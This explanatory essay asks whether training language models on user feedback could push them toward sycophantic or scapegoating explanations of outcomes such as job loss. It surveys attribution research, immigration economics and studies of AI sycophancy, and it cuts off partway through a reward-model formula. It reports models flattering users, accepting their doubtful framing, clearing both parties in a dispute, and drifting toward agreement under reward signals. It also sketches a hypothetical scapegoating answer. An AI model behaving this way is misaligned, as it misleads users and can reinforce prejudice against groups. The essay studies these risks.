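# Could training on user feedback lead a language model to give prejudiced explanations of social outcomes?

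## Prejudiced explanations and training on feedback

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In the second stage, called preference tuning, developers adjust the model toward answers rated higher by people or by a second model that imitates people's judgments. Preference tuning accounts for much of what makes chatbots pleasant and useful, but a well-known side effect is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

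Social psychologists have studied how people explain what happens to them since the 1950s. They have repeatedly found that people tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame their failures on something else. Sometimes they blame a social group. If users also reward a chatbot for such explanations, preference tuning could in principle push it toward blaming immigrants, the rich, the poor, men, women or anyone else for unemployment, crime, poverty or a personal failure. But people can favor an explanation without rewarding a chatbot for it, and even users who reward flattery may not reward prejudice.

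### A lost job

Suppose an American warehouse lets a 56-year-old packer go, and she asks a chatbot whether immigrants are to blame.

An evidence-weighing answer would tell her what economists have found about immigration and employment, point out that a single dismissal usually has more immediate causes, such as a lost contract or a new sorting machine, and ask what reason the warehouse gave. A consoling answer would acknowledge that losing the job is hard, tell her that it doesn't reflect on her worth, and offer help with her next application, without blaming anyone. A scapegoating answer would agree that immigrants took her job, and many others, because they undercut everyone and care nothing for the people already here.

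The answer that weighs the evidence is harder to write than it looks, because a flat no would be incomplete. The National Academies' *New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016), which summarizes an expert panel's review of the American research, reports little evidence that immigration significantly affects the overall employment of native-born workers. Where immigration did lower wages, the workers most likely to be affected were earlier immigrants and native-born workers who had not finished high school.

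Some local episodes look worse for native employment. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2017), in *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment*, studied a policy that let Czech workers commute to jobs on the German side of the border, and found a sharp fall in native employment there. Dustmann, Otten and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Immigration on Places and People*, re-examined this episode using records that follow individual workers. For each percentage point that immigrants gained in a region's employment, native employment fell by 0.87 percent over three years. But the chance that a worker who already had a job would lose it rose by only 0.14 percent, and that effect had vanished after five years. Most of the decline came from fewer natives starting work in the region.

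Immigration probably isn't why the packer lost her old job. It could make it harder for her to find a new one, at least in a place with a large and sudden inflow, since Dustmann and colleagues found that older workers and people already looking for work were hurt most. But the Czech workers commuted, so they added to the supply of labor without adding to local demand for goods. Immigrants who settle also rent, shop and eat locally, so their effect on her search may be smaller.

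Evidence from a rise in immigration arrests points the other way. *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) compared American areas where arrests jumped with areas where they rose less, and found that fewer US-born men were also at work where arrests jumped. *Beyond arrests*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the fall in their employment rate at 0.6 percentage points. However, a wave of arrests also depresses local business, so its effect is not simply the reverse of immigration's. Economists still disagree about how immigration affects American workers. *A Compendium of Recent Academic Work Showing Negative Impacts of Immigration*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that advocates lower immigration, gathers studies with mixed or negative findings for those workers. A chatbot would be misinforming the packer if it told her the question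 was settled either way.

### How people assign causes

An attribution is the cause that a person or a model gives for an outcome. Fritz Heider, who founded the study of attributions, proposed in 1958 that people trace the result of an action either to something within the person or to something in the environment. These are internal and external causes. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, recounts how he and his colleagues added a further property, whether the cause is lasting or passing, and so arranged four common explanations of success and failure in a square. The packer could reach for any of them:

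| | Lasting | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Ability: "I was never quick enough for that line." | Effort: "I let things slide this year." |
| External | Difficulty: "Nobody could meet those quotas." | Luck: "Our biggest customer happened to go under." |

Weiner later decided that the two-by-two scheme was too neat. Ability can change because people learn, many people see laziness as a fixed trait, and some think of luck as something a person has. He also added a third property, whether anyone could have controlled the cause, and tied all three to emotions such as anger, guilt and pity. The link to emotions matters for blame. For example, the packer has little reason to be angry at a bankrupt customer, but she has much more if she thinks somebody chose to push her out.

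Blaming a group is hard to classify in this scheme. "Immigrants took my job" gives an external cause for the packer, but it usually relies on a supposed internal and lasting trait of other people, such as greed or dishonesty. Counting internal and external causes would therefore miss the prejudice unless the researcher also recorded whose traits were involved. This is roughly why *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes that language models select for people from different groups. Another reason for caution is that most research on the four causes concerns exams, sports and other achievements, and Weiner noted that few studies had gone beyond them.

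Three tendencies in how people explain events bear on the packer's case, and they differ in how close they come to prejudice. The self-serving bias is the furthest from it because it doesn't involve a group. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a tendency to give more internal, stable and global (affecting many areas of life) causes for good events than for bad ones. The packer would show this bias if she credited her skill when she passed a forklift test but blamed a badly maintained truck when she failed.

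In 1979 the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described a version that works between groups, which he called the "ultimate attribution error". When members of another group do something bad, people who are prejudiced against that group attribute it to character. When its members do something good, the same people explain it away as luck, special advantage, unusual effort or an exception. For example, someone prejudiced against immigrants might blame an immigrant colleague's theft from the stockroom on character, but a native-born colleague's theft on debts. If the immigrant colleague earned a promotion, the same person might assume that management had a quota to fill.

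Scapegoating means blaming a group for a harm it did not cause, or caused only in small part. In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012) argue that people do this either to relieve guilt over a harm they may have contributed to or to regain a sense of control when a harm has no clear cause. In their experiments, people blamed a scapegoat more after reading that environmental damage came from their own behavior, and also after reading that its causes were unknown. Guilt accounted for the increase in the first case, and a loss of perceived control accounted for it in the second. The scapegoat in the opening study was the oil industry, so the target need not be weak or unpopular with only one political side. For the same reason, the study shows how people shift blame but provides little evidence about prejudice against an ethnic or religious group.

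A follow-up study by Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2013), *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, is closer to the packer's question. Participants read different explanations of why working-class Americans were suffering, and some read that their own group was at fault. These participants grew angrier at illegal immigrants, and more willing to punish them, when the researchers portrayed immigrants as a plausible source of the harm. When the researchers portrayed immigrants as an implausible source, participants instead reported more collective guilt and more support for making amends. The participants were explaining other people's hardship, while the packer is explaining her own. Still, the result depended on whether somebody had presented the group as a credible culprit, and a chatbot's answer could present a group that way.

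### Prejudiced or merely contested

People who disagree about unemployment are mostly not prejudiced. Furnham (1982), in *Explanations for unemployment in Britain*, found that employed people believed more in individualistic explanations of unemployment, and less in societal ones, than unemployed people did. Conservative voters gave individualistic explanations more importance than Labour voters did, and societal explanations less. Both kinds of cause operate in any economy, and how much weight each deserves depends partly on values because the evidence can't fully settle it. A model that leaned toward one kind of explanation would have a political slant, which may be a problem but is different from prejudice.

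A prejudiced explanation blames an outcome on a social group or its supposed traits when the evidence does not support it. "You lost your job because immigrants are parasites" is a prejudiced explanation, whereas "Immigration should be lower, because it makes hiring harder for people without diplomas" is a contested political claim about numbers and policy. The same distinction applies to complaints from the left. "The owners closed the site because shareholders stood to gain" may be true or false of a given warehouse, but "rich people ruin lives because they enjoy it" condemns a class of people for a trait nobody has shown them to have. Individualistic explanations can also be prejudiced, because the unemployed are a group too. Telling the packer that people without work are lazy stereotypes her, much as she might stereotype the immigrants.

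Three checks help to separate the cases.

The most important test is whether the explanation matches the evidence on both the direction and the size of an effect. In a town where many immigrants have recently arrived, "Immigration may make your job search a bit harder" passes this test, but "Immigrants are why you are out of work" fails because it presents a small and uncertain contribution as the whole cause.

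The next check is whether the explanation treats individuals as instances of a group. Suppose the warehouse has since hired a man from Honduras. An answer fails this check if it attributes motives to him because of his nationality, or if it presents his conduct, good or bad, as proof of what Hondurans are like.

Finally, one can test an explanation by changing the group and keeping the facts the same. If the same number of workers had started commuting to the German border region from elsewhere in Germany, an explanation based on supply and demand would need little change, but the remark that the newcomers care nothing for the people already here would sound bizarre. The test should cover political targets as well as ethnic ones. For example, it should check whether a model that refuses to blame immigrants for low wages will readily blame pensioners for high rents.

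Each check leaves disputed cases. Scapegoating requires that the harm be due largely to other causes, but there is no agreed threshold for how large their share must be, and in a town like those on the Czech border reasonable people will draw the line in different places. If the packer suspects that her manager dismissed her for her age, solid evidence that employers in general discriminate against older workers would make that worth raising, but it would not establish that this manager did so. How confident an answer can be about her case is open to argument. Swapping groups only works when their circumstances are comparable. Immigrants differ from commuters in legal status, in qualifications and sometimes in the wages they will accept, so an answer may rightly change when the group does, and people who disagree about those facts will disagree about which swaps are fair. Such cases are better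 labelled "contested", because a study that counts them as prejudice measures its authors' politics as well as the model.

### From ratings to a trained model

A language model can already produce all three answers to the packer before it is trained on any feedback. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict text from books, news and web forums, which includes careful economics, kind words and a great deal of scapegoating. Later training changes how likely each answer is.

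OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps in training ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight developers give each signal shapes the resulting model.

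Human ratings often come from paid annotators, who compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, usually under written guidelines. People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so companies train a reward model on the annotators' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that estimates how people would have judged the answer. Training then pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. If annotators regularly preferred one kind of answer, whether it weighed the evidence or scapegoated a group, the reward model would tend to score that kind higher, and the chatbot would drift toward it.

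User feedback differs from annotators' judgments. The packer sees one answer and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though she will more likely click nothing. She has no guidelines and no other answer to compare, so a thumbs-up for the scapegoating answer would not mean that she had considered the evidence-weighing one and rejected it. She is also judging an explanation of her own misfortune, which an annotator would not be. And the users who click may not resemble those who don't. User feedback is still useful, however, and annotators may also prefer answers that agree with them. Users often know things that an annotator cannot, such as whether the advice worked, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

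In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI believed that the update's several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. The company tested it on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. It launched the update largely because these users seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. User approval can therefore shape a chatbot without entering the training data, by influencing which version is released. The faults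 OpenAI lists include flattery and fueling anger, but not blaming social groups. The episode therefore shows that user feedback can change a model's behavior, but not that it has led a model to give prejudiced explanations.

### What a model could "adopt"

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 percent considered sycophancy a significant problem, though they differed considerably over which behaviors qualify. The researchers distinguish deference to a user's position from deference to the user as a person, and open deference from deference through framing, omission or tone. The scapegoating answer openly defers to the packer's stated suspicions. A subtler answer could support them using only true statements, by quoting the 0.87 percent fall in regional employment and leaving out the 0.14 percent figure.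 For a user who wanted to hear that immigration harms nobody, the answer would instead quote the 0.14 percent figure and leave out the 0.87 percent. Even the consoling answer can be sycophantic if it leaves a false statement by the packer uncorrected. Of the papers reviewed, 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable claims and only 16 with covert slanting on matters of opinion, which might be the easiest form for a prejudiced explanation to take.

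A model can move toward a user's view without being sycophantic. If the packer adds that the warehouse replaced her whole shift with workers on temporary visas, the model's answer should change. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal to count as sycophancy only the movement beyond what a rational agent would make on the same evidence, though this leaves open how far a rational agent would move.

A model could "adopt" prejudiced explanations in two senses. In conditional agreement, it gives a prejudiced explanation only to users who seem to want one. A packer who writes that foreigners have ruined her town is told that immigrants are to blame, while a student who asks why warehouse workers lose their jobs gets an economic explanation. In the second sense, the model's default explanation changes, which is the one it gives when the prompt reveals nothing about the user's views or identity. The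 student is then also told that immigrants are to blame. Both senses concern a model's outputs rather than its beliefs or intentions. Ye and colleagues likewise treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models produce, since intent is seldom observable.

Training on user feedback could plausibly teach a model either to match its explanations to each user's views or to lean toward blaming a particular group whoever is asking. If users reveal their views in their prompts and reward agreement, the model can gain approval by matching its explanation to the user. If prompts reveal little but the people whose ratings count tend to blame a particular group, the model can gain approval by shifting its answer for everyone. Asking the model neutral questions before and after training could reveal such a shift. A model that matches its answers to users need not favor one explanation overall. It could blame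 immigrants when answering one user, native-born bigots when answering another and the rich when answering a third, so its answers might look balanced when averaged over all users.

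## What people approve of when an answer assigns blame

Whether training on feedback could shift a model's explanations depends on what people reward. Experiments have measured how much people like a chatbot that takes their side, mostly in quarrels between individuals. The evidence on blaming groups is less direct and comes from research on political bias, from social media and from records of which answers raters chose.

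### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11,587 prompts to four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They then calculated the share of answers that approved of what the user had done or planned, counting only answers that clearly approved or disapproved.

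To judge whether that share was high, the researchers compared it with people's answers. They had human answers to 3,027 general requests for advice, which came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The people who wrote them approved of the asker's action 39 percent of the time. Overall, the researchers report that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

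A harder test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, so the human approval rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. They also approved of 47 percent of a set of plainly problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Reddit voters have their own norms, but the result held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgments instead. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, though what people like to hear probably changes more slowly than the models do.

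Three experiments with 2,405 American participants tested that preference. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it. The endorsing chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

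Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 percent higher. In the live chats, the difference in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is modest, but preference tuning uses many ratings, so a small, consistent difference could push a model toward flattery if nothing else in the training signal opposed it. Cheng and colleagues found no demographic group, personality trait or attitude to AI that reliably changed the size of participants' preference for flattery, and the preference persisted when they told participants that a human had written the answer.

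The flattering answers also shifted blame, since telling users they did nothing wrong implies that the other person was mostly at fault. After the live chats, participants who had talked to the endorsing model felt 25 percent more in the right than the others, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had not. This may be partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

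Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They might have noticed the flattery if someone had asked about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that measures this, and people in the study rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots built to be less so. But a thumbs-up button doesn't record whether users found the answer uncritical.

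Participants saw either an approving or a disapproving answer, never a neutral one, because the researchers had found that people often read neutral answers as approving. So the difference in ratings could come from liking praise, disliking criticism, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that affirmation and challenge may each have separate effects, so it compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives. This matters for the packer because the evidence-weighing answer disputes her theory about immigrants without accusing her of anything, and she may mind that less than the participants minded a verdict against them.

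She might prefer a one-sided answer even if she doesn't want to be flattered. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the chatbot offered even numbers at random, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose its examples, 5.9 percent did. Participants' confidence rose about as much with this chatbot as with one told to confirm their guesses.

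Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person will grow more certain without getting closer to the truth if they treat examples chosen to fit their guess as independent evidence. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", for instance, a chatbot might reply with 8, 10, 12 because those numbers fit the guess. A chatbot could likewise give the packer one true story after another of employers who replaced local staff with immigrants. She would have reason to find the answer informative, and she could give it a thumbs-up in good faith.

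### Agreeing with both parties

A model that sides with a user against the Reddit vote might just have different moral standards from the voters. To check for this in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for flattery in personal and social matters, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the viewpoint of the person at fault. A model that applies the same standards to both versions, whatever those standards are, should clear one party and fault the other.

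On average, the 11 models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for a small Llama model. Some of these answers may be defensible, since a story retold from the wrongdoer's side can leave out what made that person look bad. But this probably doesn't explain half of them, or why models that read the same stories differed so much. The researchers ran these tests between March and September 2025, so newer models may do better.

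In those tests the models could answer only with a verdict. When they wrote freely, they accepted both parties' framing in 76 percent of pairs, taking each person's account of the situation as given. GPT-5 did this in 81 percent of pairs, despite its fairly low rate of double acquittals. A model can therefore give consistent verdicts when forced to choose and still accept each user's account in ordinary conversation.

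An unfounded explanation is most likely to be accepted when it is part of the asker's framing. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,777 advice-forum statements that rested on a doubtful assumption, such as an overgeneralization or an unsupported claim about causes, and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86 percent of the time. One user attributed a lack of successful relationships to constant self-improvement, a flattering explanation that a Llama model called a "fascinating and introspective observation". On general requests for advice, human answers also often accepted the asker's framing, doing so 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the models.

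If the same habit extended to groups, it would amount to conditional agreement. The benchmark doesn't test whether it does, because its stories are about conflicts between individuals.

### Which answers raters chose

ELEPHANT measures how models behave, so it doesn't show which answers people reward. If ratings taught models to flatter, the answers raters preferred should contain more flattery than the ones they rejected. Cheng and colleagues checked this in existing collections of ratings. In 1,445 pairs of answers to requests for advice, 38 percent of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless models, the figures were 5 and 4 percent. The differences are statistically reliable but small.

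They found no significant difference between preferred and rejected answers in accepting the user's framing. That counts somewhat against the worry about group blame, because a question like "Why do immigrants get all the jobs?" has the blame in its premise. But in HH-RLHF, more than half of the preferred answers and more than half of the rejected ones accepted the framing. When both answers in a pair accept it, the rater can't object to it by choosing one over the other.

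Raters often have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with the user, because the user is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid before checking which answer raters had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

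| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that pits models against each other | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account, familiar since Sharma and colleagues' 2023 work, that human ratings teach models to flatter.

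Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters are users choosing the answer they like, so of the three groups they are the closest to someone like the packer clicking a thumbs-up. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin. Their preference for agreement also roughly doubled when the stakes were high, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, whereas among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their raters, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone. Still, it would be unwise to assume that users reward the same things as paid annotators. The category of invalid moral or interpersonal claims also doesn't separate claims about social groups from claims about spouses and flatmates.

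### From a personal opponent to a group

Psychologists have good evidence that people prefer explanations that suit them. In a meta-analysis of 266 studies, Mezulis and colleagues found an average self-serving bias of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, although the bias was much smaller in Asian samples than in American ones. The evidence for a similar bias toward one's own group is less consistent. In 1990, the psychologist Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies of this group bias, which Pettigrew called the "ultimate attribution error", and found that people often explained events in ways that favored their own group, but not in every comparison.

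These studies mostly asked people to produce explanations, but research on political bias comes closer to the task of rating someone else's. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments in which people evaluated information that either supported or challenged their politics. People judged otherwise comparable information more favorably when it supported their politics, with an average correlation of about 0.25, and liberals and conservatives did so to nearly the same degree. If this carries over to chatbots, users on the left and the right would both give higher ratings to explanations that blame whoever they already blame.

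Some evidence suggests that people also approve of a chatbot taking their side outside personal quarrels. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet participants rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. But agreeing with an attitude doesn't require blaming a group. A chatbot could agree with the packer that immigration should be lower without criticizing immigrants.

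Social media provides much larger samples of how people react to hostility toward groups. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. A post's odds of being shared rose 67 percent with each additional word referring to the opposing political side. Such words predicted sharing better than negative or moralizing language did, and they also predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook.

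A model trained to maximize sharing would be rewarded for talking about political enemies. But people also share posts that appall them, so sharing isn't the same as approval. The posts were also public and written for a partisan audience, whereas the packer is asking a question in private. The groups in question were Democrats and Republicans, and people may feel freer to disparage political opponents than to disparage an ethnic minority. Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood argued in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015) that social norms restrain the expression of racial hostility but exert no similar pressure on hostility between parties. If they are right, user feedback would push a model most strongly toward blaming whichever groups its users feel free to dislike, and those groups would vary with the users.

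What people click on can also differ from what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for people, largely by predicting their engagement, with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. They report that the algorithm showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and that people did not prefer the political tweets it chose. A simulated feed based on what users said they wanted had less hostile content, but it may also have leaned further toward views they already held.

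Asking people for a considered judgment may therefore make answers less hostile without making them less likely to agree with the user. The packer would then get an answer that gently confirms her view of immigration without the insults, but it could still be prejudiced.

A thumbs-up is somewhere between a share and a considered judgment. The user is deliberately evaluating the answer, but doing so takes a second and requires no reasons. Even slower ratings can be erratic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, that received scores of 89 and 15, although its quality couldn't explain the difference. If ratings are this noisy on a question with a correct answer, a single thumbs-up for a scapegoating answer is very weak evidence of what the user believes.

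### Whether raters penalize prejudice

The evidence so far suggests that people could reward an answer that blames a group they dislike, but many people would mark such an answer down. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that raters were more likely to reject the more toxic of two answers, though the toxicity of preferred and rejected answers overlapped heavily.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find the recurring ways in which paired answers differed, and had a language model describe each difference. They then tested which differences predicted the raters' choices when answer length was held constant, and did this for seven datasets. Most studies of ratings instead start with a suspicion, such as that raters like long answers, and then test it.

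Raters in different datasets wanted different things. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the strongest preference was against refusals. An answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and often lost to one with toxic content. The examples in the paper are mostly sexual, crude or macabre fiction, such as a story that strongly hints at cannibalism among plane crash survivors. They show that some users reward a model for doing what it is asked, however unsavory, but they provide little evidence about prejudice. The indirect risk is that a user could ask outright for a prejudiced explanation and then rate the model down for declining.

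A fairly small number of such votes can matter. Movva and colleagues reversed the raters' choice in 1,000 of the Arena comparisons where a refusal had most clearly lost, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a test of safe behavior was 46.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the reward model trained on the original votes. The two models performed about the same on other tests.

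Raters elsewhere were more restrained. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers favored a neutral tone without profanity by 14 points, and marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests by the same amount. The most relevant dataset is PRISM, whose organizers encouraged annotators to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. These annotators favored a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language by 9 points. They marked down answers that asserted definite opinions by 8 points, but marked down answers that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic by 14. They seem to prefer something close to the evidence-weighing answer, and this is the best evidence here that feedback needn't favor scapegoating. They would mark down a scapegoating answer for its tone, but it is less clear that they would mark down a calm, well-organized answer that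 made the same accusation.

The method is also limited because raters can only express a preference about something on which the answers differ. If neither answer to the packer blames immigrants, or if both do, we can't tell from her choice whether she likes the blame. None of the features that Movva and colleagues list describes blaming a social group for an outcome, but this doesn't mean that raters were indifferent to such answers. The answers may have been rare in these datasets, too scattered for the method to pick out, or folded into broader features such as inflammatory language.

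Even a clear preference can be misinterpreted. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the answers brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant, such as in response to a question about what to wear to a formal event. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Likewise, if raters rejected answers that mention immigrants, one would have to check whether the raters objected to the prejudice or only to the digression.

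A rater also has to recognize prejudice to penalize it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to rate how toxic social media posts were and measured the raters' beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. More conservative participants showed the same tendencies on average.

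These are correlations in judgments of toxicity, and nobody in the study chose between two explanations. But they suggest that a rater who already believes a group is lazy or dishonest may see an answer saying so as frank, and an answer disputing it as evasive. The study focused on prejudice against Black Americans, so it doesn't show how well raters notice contempt for, say, evangelical Christians, police officers or the rich. There is no obvious reason to expect people on only one political side to overlook prejudices they share, and Ditto and colleagues' results suggest that people on both sides would.

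### What the inference still needs

The argument for worrying about group blame is roughly that people give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side against another person or agrees with their attitudes. By this argument, people who hold a group responsible for their troubles will give higher ratings to a chatbot that blames the group.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't establish it, mainly because they compared flattery with answers that disapproved of the user. A chatbot could also take the packer's side by consoling her. Feedback would favor scapegoating only if people like her rated it above consolation as well as correction.

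There are reasons to think that some of them would. The packer asked whether immigrants were to blame, and consolation doesn't answer that question. Raters in several datasets that Movva and colleagues examined disliked answers that hedged or deflected. Rothschild and colleagues' experiments also suggest that blaming a culprit can restore a sense of control when a harm has no clear cause. Sympathy alone may not do that. But an answer that named the lost contract or the new sorting machine would also give her a cause, and she might find it more useful because it would tell her something about which jobs to apply for next.

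The user's stake may also differ. The forum posts are about personal quarrels, and someone who has quarreled with a friend wants to hear that they behaved well. If the packer doesn't feel accused of anything, blaming immigrants does less for her self-image than winning an argument would, and the comparison with quarrels will overstate how much she would reward an answer that blames them. But if she privately fears that she lost the job because she had become slow, such an answer may help her self-image a great deal.

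Finally, the average rater's preferences may not predict what a model learns from feedback, because the model can give different users different answers. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot why they lost their jobs, and 10 of them write that foreigners have ruined their town. Suppose also that 7 of those 10 would rate a scapegoating answer above the alternatives, but only 5 of the other 90 would. If the model gave everyone the scapegoating answer, it would please 12 people and put off 88, so feedback would discourage it. If it gave that answer only to the 10, it would please 7 and put off 3. The numbers are invented, but they show how feedback from a population that mostly dislikes prejudice could still reward a model for agreeing with prejudiced users, because most of the people who would object never see the answer.

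Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was stronger in conversations where the user had signaled little openness to disagreement. The users who most firmly blame a group may therefore also give the feedback that most favors answers agreeing with them.

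## How ratings become a reward for agreement

Raters' preference for answers that agree with them can weaken or strengthen when developers fit a reward model to the ratings, and again when they train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. Researchers have worked out much of the mathematics and tested it on false factual beliefs, but they have studied beliefs about who is to blame far less.

### Early evidence from Claude 2

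In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to trace sycophancy to ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater had chosen an answer. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers.

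The researchers next examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human ratings of helpfulness and AI ratings of harmlessness. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). Choosing from more answers reduced sycophancy, making the model less likely to give in to a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, Claude 2 repeated mistakes about who wrote a poem more often and tailored its feedback more to whether the user liked a text.

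The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. This is fairly encouraging for the evidence-weighing answer to the packer, which includes an explanation. The endorsements were also unusually hard to beat, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers also tended to choose the correction with an explanation, though less reliably when the misconception was hard.

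### From choices to scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when ratings will produce a reward that favors agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

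P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

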